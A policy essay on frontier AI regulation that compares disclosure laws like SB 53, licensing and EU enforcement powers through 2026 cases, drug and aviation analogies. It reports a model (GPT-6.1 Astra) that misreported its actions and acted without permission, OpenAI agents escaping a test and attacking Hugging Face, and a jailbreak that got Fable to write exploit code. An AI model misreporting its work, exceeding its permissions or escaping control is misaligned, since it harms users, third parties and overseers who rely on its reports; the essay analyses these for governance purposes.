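OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra when it was within days or weeks of launch. In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reports that the model wrote better than its predecessors and completed more difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was less truthful with users about what it had done and more likely to proceed without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

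Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within its authorised scope. The next version lacked this improvement, so a developer cannot assume that a new model is safe because the last one was.

Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a Washington Post report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Neither account mentions a published threshold for this judgement. But in August OpenAI had begun to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, so it may have raised its standard after the break-in.

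The cancellation interrupted OpenAI's business only briefly. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the company released two cheaper models of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived on 17 November with stricter limits on hacking, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*. Customers due a new flagship in October therefore got one 17 to 47 days late, depending on which day in October OpenAI would have chosen.

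This case still counts against the strongest form of the prohibition thesis. OpenAI was ready to release the model and changed its mind because of test results. No one has shown that a law required those tests, but a law could require a less careful developer to run similar ones.

### What the companies cited

In its four posts on Astra between 7 August and 3 September, OpenAI cited its own framework and the break-in. None of the posts mentions SB 53 or the EU's AI Act, and Jain's published remarks on GPT-6.1 Astra do not mention any law.

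On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The company's older Preparedness Framework also covers practices that, in OpenAI's description, go beyond the legal requirements. OpenAI invoked the Preparedness Framework when it delayed Astra.

The two documents overlap, so OpenAI may have had a legal motive. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published framework, and OpenAI's lawyers may have warned that releasing Astra without the promised safeguards would be illegal. The Code of Practice also directs signatories not to proceed with a model whose risks they consider unacceptable. Such duties can influence a company's decision even if its blog post doesn't mention them.

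But OpenAI's behaviour can be explained without SB 53. The company first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, two years before the law took effect. In June 2025, it announced extra safeguards and testing because its models were approaching the framework's High threshold for biology. It was therefore following the same procedure before the law, although the biology case did not involve a comparable delay.

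SB 53's fines are too small to have mattered much. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. If a company spent $5 million on computing for that work, the monitoring would cost about $1 million, which is the maximum fine for one violation.

### Which causes came early enough

The table shows which events came early enough to have influenced each decision. Timing rules out several explanations, because the supposed cause came after the decision.

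| Possible cause | Date in 2026 | Mythos restriction | Training pause | Astra delay | GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 in force | 1 January | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Federal order against Anthropic's models | 12 June | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face break-in | July | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fines available under the AI Act | 2 August | No | Only by anticipation | Yes | Yes |
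| Jacob Coxon's public resignation | Early September | No | No | No | Yes |

The worrying test results explain the timing of the Astra delay better than the European Commission's new power to fine developers does. OpenAI had received the results in the few days before it announced the delay. The Commission gained its power five days before the announcement, but OpenAI had known about that date for two years.

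The break-in is by far the strongest explanation for the training pause. OpenAI gave it as the reason, acted immediately and changed the controls that had failed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI still attributed its new safeguards to the break-in four months later, in its 18 November document *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI also acknowledged in that document that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

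The break-in probably affected the Astra decision too. OpenAI cited it along with the test results when explaining the slowdown, and would have found it hard to release a model that was better at hacking three weeks after its existing agents had attacked another company. The two causes can't be completely separated, but the framework would have required a response to a Critical result even without the break-in.

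Political pressure is a less likely cause. Senator Bernie Sanders warned AI companies that the Senate might act if they did not slow down, and TechSpot noted that OpenAI published its 18 August post little more than a week later. By then OpenAI had paused some of its training and had probably announced the Astra delay. The threat may have encouraged the company to publicise its caution.

Staff pressure could have mattered from July, when employees of frontier laboratories signed their letter on slowing automated AI development. The public resignations came too late to affect the August decisions but early enough to affect the September one. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) lists departures and former researchers' warnings among the events that preceded a staff meeting at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary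 pause with rivals. *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (The Irish Times, 2026) notes that Altman and Amodei also joined a public call for slower development that month. After that, launching a model that its own testers considered unreliable would have embarrassed OpenAI.

The government does not appear to have requested the Astra delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans. But OpenAI had a reason to show that it could restrain itself. It knew that officials could intervene, since they had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June and had pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The administration was also briefing selected companies on its new review framework in the same week as the Astra announcement.

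There is little evidence that planned share offerings caused any of this. Anthropic published its prospectus in October, six months after it restricted Mythos. A planned offering could push a company either way, since the company would want to avoid a disaster but also to show investors a new flagship model and the revenue from it.

Commercial motives differ from case to case, and with the first Astra they favoured release. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes a company trying to regain the initiative with a model that it said surpassed Anthropic's best. Eight days after the launch, Siddiqui reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand for Astra. The shortage might have made a delay less costly, but the evidence of it dates from after the release.

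GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would have annoyed paying customers, because businesses do not want an agent that takes unauthorised steps in their systems and then gives a false account of them. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to cancel it, so the cancellation is weak evidence of what the company would do with a model that pleased its customers but endangered other people. The Mythos restriction and the Astra delay are better evidence, since the people most at risk from a skilled hacking model are those its users attack.

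The companies' own judgement and policies explain more of the delays, restrictions and cancellations than any other cause, and the break-in explains much of what OpenAI did from July onwards. SB 53 may have made OpenAI more reluctant to violate its framework, but no public document shows this.

### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had faced a similar decision earlier under the same law, SB 53, and went ahead with releasing GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for hacking ability, one level below Critical.

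The Midas Project, the watchdog behind the complaint described earlier, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI said the safeguards were required only for models that can work alone for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it. It had no direct measure of how long the model could work alone, so it relied on indirect tests and its staff's judgement to conclude that the requirement did not apply.

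The watchdog's complaint had no visible effect on the release. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling or fine has established whether OpenAI broke the law. The episode still shows that a developer can release a model while a serious dispute about its own stop rule is unresolved.

In February OpenAI interpreted an unclear rule in favour of release. In August it treated uncertainty about whether Astra had reached the Critical level as a reason to hold back. SB 53 was in force both times, so the law alone cannot explain the difference. Astra was a more dangerous model, and the break-in had already happened by August. Either could explain the change, but two cases are too few to show which did.

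A supporter of SB 53 could fairly answer that the complaint itself may have made OpenAI more careful. This is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the order of events. SB 53 allowed the Midas Project to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, when before 2026 a watchdog could accuse a company only of breaking a promise. That experience may have led OpenAI's lawyers to insist on a cautious reading in August.

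### Promises that became weaker

SB 53 enforces whatever a developer has promised, so it restrains developers less when they weaken their promises, as some have done. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, has criticised leading developers for retreating from promises to pause. The record at Anthropic and OpenAI supports at least part of that criticism.

Axios notes that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training, described earlier. It did so within two months of SB 53 making such commitments enforceable. The timing fits the worry that the law gives companies a reason to promise less, but Anthropic gave competition as its reason and might well have made the same change without the law.

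The main loophole in OpenAI's framework predates SB 53. Since April 2025, the framework has allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The framework also lets the company's leaders reject recommendations from its internal safety group, though a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI did not invoke the provision about rivals when it delayed Astra.

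Companies that weaken their safety commitments do not always become less cautious. Anthropic restricted Mythos two months after dropping its commitment to pause, and in November it paused general releases of new advanced models. This is reassuring about Anthropic, but it points to a limitation of SB 53, which enforces companies' written rules. If a company's restraint depends more on its judgement at the time than on those rules, the law will not cover much of what restrains it.

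OpenAI began to change its framework while Astra was on hold, announcing on 18 August that the framework needed to cover more of the training process. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as rewriting the whole rulebook, but OpenAI said it would build on the existing framework. The changes OpenAI described were stricter. There is no sign that it lowered the Critical threshold to release Astra, and it justified the release under the existing framework.

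OpenAI was slow to turn its new rules into formal commitments. On 28 September, the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. Six weeks after announcing the overhaul and a month after restarting its largest run, it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. SB 53 requires a company to comply with its published framework, but this duty does not cover practices that the framework leaves out, and the company can drop those without having to publish a justification.

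## What licensing and prohibition can and cannot stop

SB 53 let OpenAI decide for itself to release GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and to hold back Astra in August. Under a licensing system, an authority would make those decisions, and a model would stay off the market until its developer had shown that it was safe enough.

### Making a test result binding

The change matters most when a confident developer's model fails a test. The hypothetical developer that put the chance of disaster at 0.5% would release its model even after a failed test, but a licensing authority could deny it a license because of that result.

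Suppose developers as confident as this one apply to release 100 models, two of which would be disastrous, and the authority refuses every model that fails the test. As before, a disastrous model has a 30% chance of failing and a harmless one a 5% chance. On average, the authority blocks 0.6 of the two disastrous models and 4.9 of the 98 harmless ones. If the law only required developers to run the test, they would release all 100 unless outside pressure stopped them. But the authority approves a disastrous model 70% of the time, and customers may trust a licensed model more than they should.

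In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Neel Guha and co-authors examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and doubted that governments had the technical means or expertise to make any of them work well. For example, a licensing authority needs criteria for judging whether a model is safe, and researchers had not agreed on any.

Running more tests of the same quality wouldn't solve this. If the authority ran three independent tests like the one above and refused any model that failed one, it would on average block about 1.3 of the two disastrous models, but also block 14 harmless ones.

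The objection applies to disclosure too, since a developer that publishes its results relies on the same tests. But a licensing authority can wait for better evidence when a result is inconclusive. This makes licensing safer than disclosure when tests are poor, but also more expensive.

### Who proposes licences and bans

Markus Anderljung and co-authors, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued in an influential early paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), that governments should set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards, possibly by licensing frontier models. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license the developers of advanced AI.

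The two senators' later bill was narrower. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarises it as creating a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying with the programme, which meant handing over information and taking part in the tests, but the bill did not require a good result before release. It left the permanent rules to a plan the department would send Congress within 360 days.

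In June 2026 Amodei called for rules that go "beyond transparency". He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed mandatory testing and auditing that would follow the example of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under his proposal, the government would block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet high standards.

Whether Amodei's proposal amounts to a licence depends on what happens when the evidence is unclear. The FAA certifies aircraft before they go on sale, but Amodei also wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find to pose "unacceptable risks". If blocking requires that finding, a model could still be released after an inconclusive assessment.

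Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. A large company can afford testing more easily than a small one. But two days after the essay appeared, Anthropic became the first company to lose its models to a government order.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligent AI (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders' office, 3 September 2026). It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had safety rules and a process for reviewing models.

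Such a ban depends on what a model can do, so nobody would have to estimate the chance of a disaster. Capability is easier to measure than safety, though a model may hide some of its abilities. The difficulty is defining superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines it to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A strict regulator could argue that this covers models already on sale.

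### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. A German company had sold it since 1957, and Merrell was confident of approval. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the month before.

Under the 1938 drug law, the application would take effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey found Merrell's safety evidence thin and returned the application as incomplete. Each time the company resubmitted it, a new 60-day period began. Merrell's staff contacted the agency about 50 times to press for approval.

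In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking thalidomide for a long time. She then asked Merrell to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy, and the company could not. That November the German doctor Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in babies, and the German manufacturer withdrew it. Merrell dropped its application in March 1962. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide.

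Kelsey held thalidomide back for 14 months without knowing about the birth defects. She only had to find Merrell's evidence inadequate. If she had needed to prove that the drug was dangerous, she would have had a weak case until November 1961. Under SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk, California's attorney general would have had to prove that an AI model was dangerous.

The outcome also depended heavily on her. In 1960 the FDA had approved another Merrell drug, MER/29, for lowering cholesterol, despite one of its own reviewers' doubts. It caused cataracts, and in 1962 investigators found that Merrell had falsified animal test results. So the same agency, under the same law, stopped one of the company's dangerous drugs and approved the other. The falsified results also suggest that Merrell's confidence was not always sincere, and a licensing authority must be able to handle applicants that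 lie.

Thalidomide reached some American patients anyway. The law let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for trials with little supervision, and Merrell handed out about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors. The FDA counted 17 affected babies in the United States and traced ten to Merrell's tablets and seven to tablets from abroad. Survivors have since argued that the true number was higher.

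Congress responded in October 1962 by tightening the rules on trials and requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked and get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman found that American companies introduced fewer than half as many new drugs each year after this law, and concluded that it had harmed patients more than it had helped them. New drug introductions also fell in other countries at around the same time, so the law probably explains only part of the decline. Still, officials who fear blame will tend to refuse approval too often, because a patient injured by a bad drug gets much more attention than one who dies waiting for a good drug.

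Kelsey's caution worked because thalidomide was already on sale in other countries, where harm to patients provided the evidence against it. If American developers release the most capable AI models first, an American regulator will have no such evidence from abroad. It could ask for a limited release to gather some, but it would have to choose the first users.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both times, false readings from a single sensor led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

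American law lets the FAA delegate the checking of a manufacturer's work to the manufacturer's own employees, and by the end of the 737 MAX's certification the FAA had delegated most of it to Boeing. During flight tests Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, but the safety assessment it had given the FAA still described the weaker version. In 2021 Boeing admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training airline pilots would need.

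Formally, Boeing needed a licence and bore the burden of proof, but in practice it did much of the judging itself. The licensing authority in an earlier example had a 90% chance of refusing a dangerous model. That chance falls to 18% if the authority examines only one model in five and leaves the rest to the developers' staff, who are already convinced the models are safe.

Regulators may be more tempted to delegate in AI than in aviation, because so many of the people who know how to test a frontier model work for the companies that build them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators and to give the evaluators computing power for their tests. The evaluators might learn much less without this help, but accepting it would mean relying on the company whose model they are judging.

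The FAA made another mistake after the first crash. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the fault might cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots of an emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The crash in Ethiopia happened three months later. The FAA could have grounded the MAX at any time, but it was slow to use that power against an aircraft it had approved.

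Once the FAA did act, it could overrule the manufacturer. On 13 March 2019, the day the United States grounded the MAX, Boeing said it still had full confidence in the aircraft's safety. The FAA kept the MAX grounded for 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software and pilots had new training requirements. A duty to publish a safety assessment could hardly have done that. Flying has also become far safer over the decades in which regulators have certified airliners, so it would be unfair to judge certification only by its worst failure.

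### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent a letter forbidding the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

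The government's reasons were hard to establish. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access (2026)*, Anthropic said the letter did not explain the national security concern. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet barred all foreigners and did not say which military uses the models made possible.

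David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly gave a fuller explanation. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. He said that the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

Anthropic disputed this, saying officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several flaws and to write code that exploited one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, every model it tried, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the government has not published evidence that contradicts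 it.

Anthropic also warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models, since nobody knows how to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The case illustrates Guha and co-authors' objection, because officials had the power to stop a release but no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify doing so.

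Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

According to Anthropic, the Fable jailbreak would score low on the first two. A government should be wary of adopting a scale the companies wrote, but even an imperfect public scale would let outsiders see why officials had acted.

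The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

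The order therefore stopped a confident developer. Anthropic thought Fable was safe enough and said so publicly, but still switched it off within hours. No disclosure duty has had so quick or clear an effect. It is doubtful that the order also prevented any harm, because attackers could apparently get the same help from other models throughout those 19 days.

The order's legal basis was also shaky. Rozenshtein considered it plausible, but noted that export law has not traditionally covered people abroad who use American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to such use, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares a user's access to a model with cloud computing, which the Commerce Department had treated as a service outside these rules. A company called Legion Legaltech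 sued over the order on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic had chosen to comply and negotiate, but another developer might go to court and might win.

### Could officials use a licence against their enemies?

Many people suspected a political motive, since the administration and Anthropic had been feuding for months. The Pentagon had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities. The R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer, who thought that "taking down Anthropic" had become one of the administration's priorities.

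Public evidence does not establish what the officials intended. But a system that makes their motives so hard to determine is already open to abuse. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples. A president could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election, or could hold back one company while allowing a competitor that the president's family has invested in to go ahead.

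Licensing by statute would make such abuse harder. Congress could require published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal, as it does for medicines and aircraft. Developers could train a model to meet published criteria, and appeals take time. But these drawbacks are not a strong argument for leaving the power in its present form, because officials have made contested decisions under secret criteria too.

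The June order may also have discouraged companies from looking for flaws. The order began with a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) warns that companies may cooperate less and be less open about vulnerabilities if the response is a recall. A licensing law would require applicants to submit their test results anyway, but the authority would still depend on partners and outside researchers to find what the applicants had missed.

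### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

Two weeks after the order, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 while they worked out how to test new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the American government had asked a domestic AI company to restrict a model before launch.

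OpenAI had shown officials the model over the preceding month and expected that it might have to stagger the release. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had not expected the government to approve each customer, or the release to start with only about 20. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and rated it below the Critical level in its own framework. It still agreed to the request, as the quickest route to a broad release. The administration gave its approval on 8 July, and OpenAI made the model generally available the next day.

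| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's action | Export-control order, three days after release | Request, before release |
| Stated reason | Foreign military intelligence; officials also cited a jailbreak | Security testing while the government prepared its framework |
| Developer's view of the risk | Comparable to models already on sale | Below the Critical level |
| Restriction | No public access for 19 days | About 20 approved companies at first; general release after 13 days |
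| What happened before wider release | New filter; promises on testing and reporting | Further testing |

OpenAI was formally free to refuse the request, but the government had just ordered a competitor's best product off the market, which probably made the request more persuasive. If so, one use of a prohibition restrained two developers. But GPT-5.6 is also a poor test of whether this kind of restraint prevents harm, because neither the government nor OpenAI has described a danger that the extra 13 days removed.

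The request came between two stages of a new federal policy. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had talked in the spring of an order under which models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". That would have put the burden of proof on developers. The executive order of 2 June instead set up a voluntary arrangement and ruled out mandatory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order still laid the groundwork for a mandatory system, because it required the government to build a benchmark that can show when a model has become dangerous.

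Under the arrangement, the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has separate agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release.

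Officials finished the framework in early August and described it to company executives, but did not publish it. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a developer cannot predict whether the framework will cover its next model, when the 30 days begin, or what happens when they end. The developer also does not know how officials choose the roughly 100 organisations that get early access, or how to appeal. The testing unit has reportedly stopped publishing its assessments. Two months later, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. In their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff and colleagues asked for a public framework set out in statute.

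De Mooy wants a fixed time limit, after which a company may release its model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. This would prevent officials from blocking a model simply by not answering. But the drug law of 1938 worked in a similar way, and thalidomide would have gone on sale under it if Kelsey had let a deadline pass. Whoever drafts a licensing law has to decide whether it is worse for officials to block a model by not answering or for a dangerous model to be released because they missed a deadline. A model that might help start an epidemic should probably stay unreleased until officials approve it, while a deadline makes more sense for one whose worst likely effect is some extra fraud.

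### Models from abroad and open weights

A country can require a licence for foreign products as well as its own, as the United States did for thalidomide, a German drug. But of the 17 American babies the FDA counted as harmed by it, seven were harmed by tablets from abroad, and model weights are much easier to import than tablets. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and a downloadable model has none after its release.

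The present framework barely covers such models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release and relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". A source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that." *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told executives they might extend the reviews to open-weight models. For an American developer, a review before release would be the last chance to keep the weights private.

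A restriction on one company can achieve little once competitors have caught up, as the Fable case shows. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was among the models that found the same flaws. When a developer is ahead, a refusal can still gain time. Anthropic's partners had nine weeks to repair software before Fable's public release, and a licensing authority could require a similar interval from a developer that did not offer one.

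Strict control may also encourage other countries to build models outside that control. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over Fable a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. This would probably happen slowly, since a frontier model takes enormous amounts of money and computing power. Countries would have less reason to build their own models if the licensing countries agreed on common standards and did not cut off one another's users without warning. Sanders and Casar's bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements for this reason, though nobody has yet shown that China would sign one.

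### Danger before anyone applies for a licence

Merrell's trial tablets did more damage in the United States than the imported ones. The equivalent in AI is a model that a developer is still testing or using only inside the company. On 8 July 2026 the government cleared GPT-5.6 for general release, after weeks of attention to who might use it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on that model, but they escaped from OpenAI's test around 9 July, and no customer was involved. A release licence would not have prevented the attack, even if the authority had understood GPT-5.6 perfectly.

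A refusal can even give a developer more reason to use a model internally, since the developer has already paid to train it and cannot sell it. The company might use the model for AI research, which would speed up development of the next one. Internal use is still safer than a public release if the main danger is misuse by strangers, but a refusal removes much less of the risk if the main danger is that the model will escape control.

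The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, made a related criticism of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI welcomed the bill but regretted that developers would not have to disclose anything before they trained a model or used it internally. Sanders and Casar's ban would apply to development as well as deployment.

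Governments could enforce a licence for training more easily than one for downloads, because a data centre large enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a March 2026 announcement from Sanders's office, calls for a halt to AI data centres to slow AI as a whole. Such a halt would affect harmless uses of AI along with dangerous ones.

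Officials deciding on a training licence would have no finished model to test, so they would have to rely on forecasts of what it could do. But they could inspect where the company planned to train and test it. Before July, an inspector could have asked OpenAI whether its agents had any way to reach the internet, how quickly its staff would notice an escape, and what had happened at RubyGems in May.

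## Disclosure backed by a power to order a stop

An inspector could put those questions to OpenAI without a licensing system, needing only the right to demand answers and the power to act on bad ones. The European Commission has had both since 2 August 2026. Developers in the EU still release models when they choose, but their duties are supposed to give the Commission enough information to stop a dangerous one.

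### The enforcement pyramid

The law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite gave the best-known account of this kind of regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They drew a regulator's options as a pyramid, with persuasion, the option used most often, at the base. The levels above it are warning letters, civil fines, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator starts with persuasion, which usually works because the company knows harsher measures can follow. The regulator moves up the pyramid while the company refuses to cooperate and moves back down once it does.

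The confident developer from earlier sections values its release at $1.75 billion after allowing for the risk of disaster. Suppose an official asks for $200 million of extra safeguards, which the company considers pointless. If refusing brings a 20% chance of an order that eliminates the release's entire value, refusing costs $350 million on average, so the company will install the safeguards. It would also install them at any other chance above about 11%.

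The same threat is much less effective at making the company cancel a release. A developer that has to withdraw a model is little worse off than one that never released it, apart from embarrassment and the cost of the launch, so it may as well try to release. If a developer is determined to go ahead, the authority will usually have to issue the order or add the threat of a large fine.

Ayres and Braithwaite's approach works only if the regulator can tell whether a company is cooperating. The regulator also needs moderate sanctions, because a regulator whose only sanction is drastic will rarely use it, and companies know that. It must be willing to use its most severe sanction against a powerful company. The regulator and the company must also deal with each other repeatedly, so that the regulator can forgive a first lapse and punish a second.

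Frontier AI fits that last condition poorly. In *Smart Regulation* (1998), Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky accepted much of the pyramid but warned against gradual escalation where the harm could be catastrophic or irreversible. If a model can help start an epidemic, a developer's first lapse may be enough to cause one. Escalation works better for habits that officials can correct over several models, such as how thoroughly a developer tests or how well it isolates its agents.

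### What the Commission can demand, and when

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), by a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, describes the Commission's powers as escalating from information requests under Article 91 of the AI Act, to evaluations under Article 92, to measures against a model under Article 93. In July 2026, the Commission added an emergency power in the procedural rules it wrote for itself.

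| Power | What triggers it | Can it come before a first release? |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission wants to check compliance; it needs no suspicion | Probably, if the company already sells models in the EU |
| Evaluation of a model (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk | Disputed |
| Structured dialogue (Articles 91 to 93) | The AI Office chooses to hold one | Yes, if the developer takes part |
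| Binding commitments (Article 93) | The developer offers them during a dialogue | Yes, if the developer offers them |
| Request to mitigate (Article 93) | An evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU | Only if the evaluation can |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall (Article 93) | The Commission finds it "necessary and appropriate" | Restriction perhaps; the others assume a release |
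| Interim measures (procedural rules) | Urgent risk of serious damage, and an apparent breach of the act | Yes |

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request mitigation only after an evaluation has raised concerns, but the clause on withdrawal contains no such condition. A court would hardly accept that withdrawing a model requires less evidence than adding a filter to it, so the Commission would probably want an evaluation first in either case.

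These measures are formally requests, but a developer that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. *Article 101* sets the same maximum for ignoring an information request, although Christoph puts it at 1%.

An evaluation could go much deeper than METR's voluntary reviews. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for a model's weights, the computers that run it and every kind of access the developer's own staff have. They can also make the developer switch off its logs so it cannot see which tests they run. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This guards against evaluators biased toward developers, but it may also count against some of the most experienced ones. Christoph already describes the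 pool of qualified evaluators as thin.

There is no overall timetable, and the Commission sets a deadline for each request. Only the fining procedure has a fixed minimum, which gives a developer at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. The Commission can evaluate a model or request its withdrawal without opening that procedure first. If it allowed two weeks for information, four for an evaluation and two for a dialogue, it could request a withdrawal after eight weeks. By comparison, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after less than eleven weeks.

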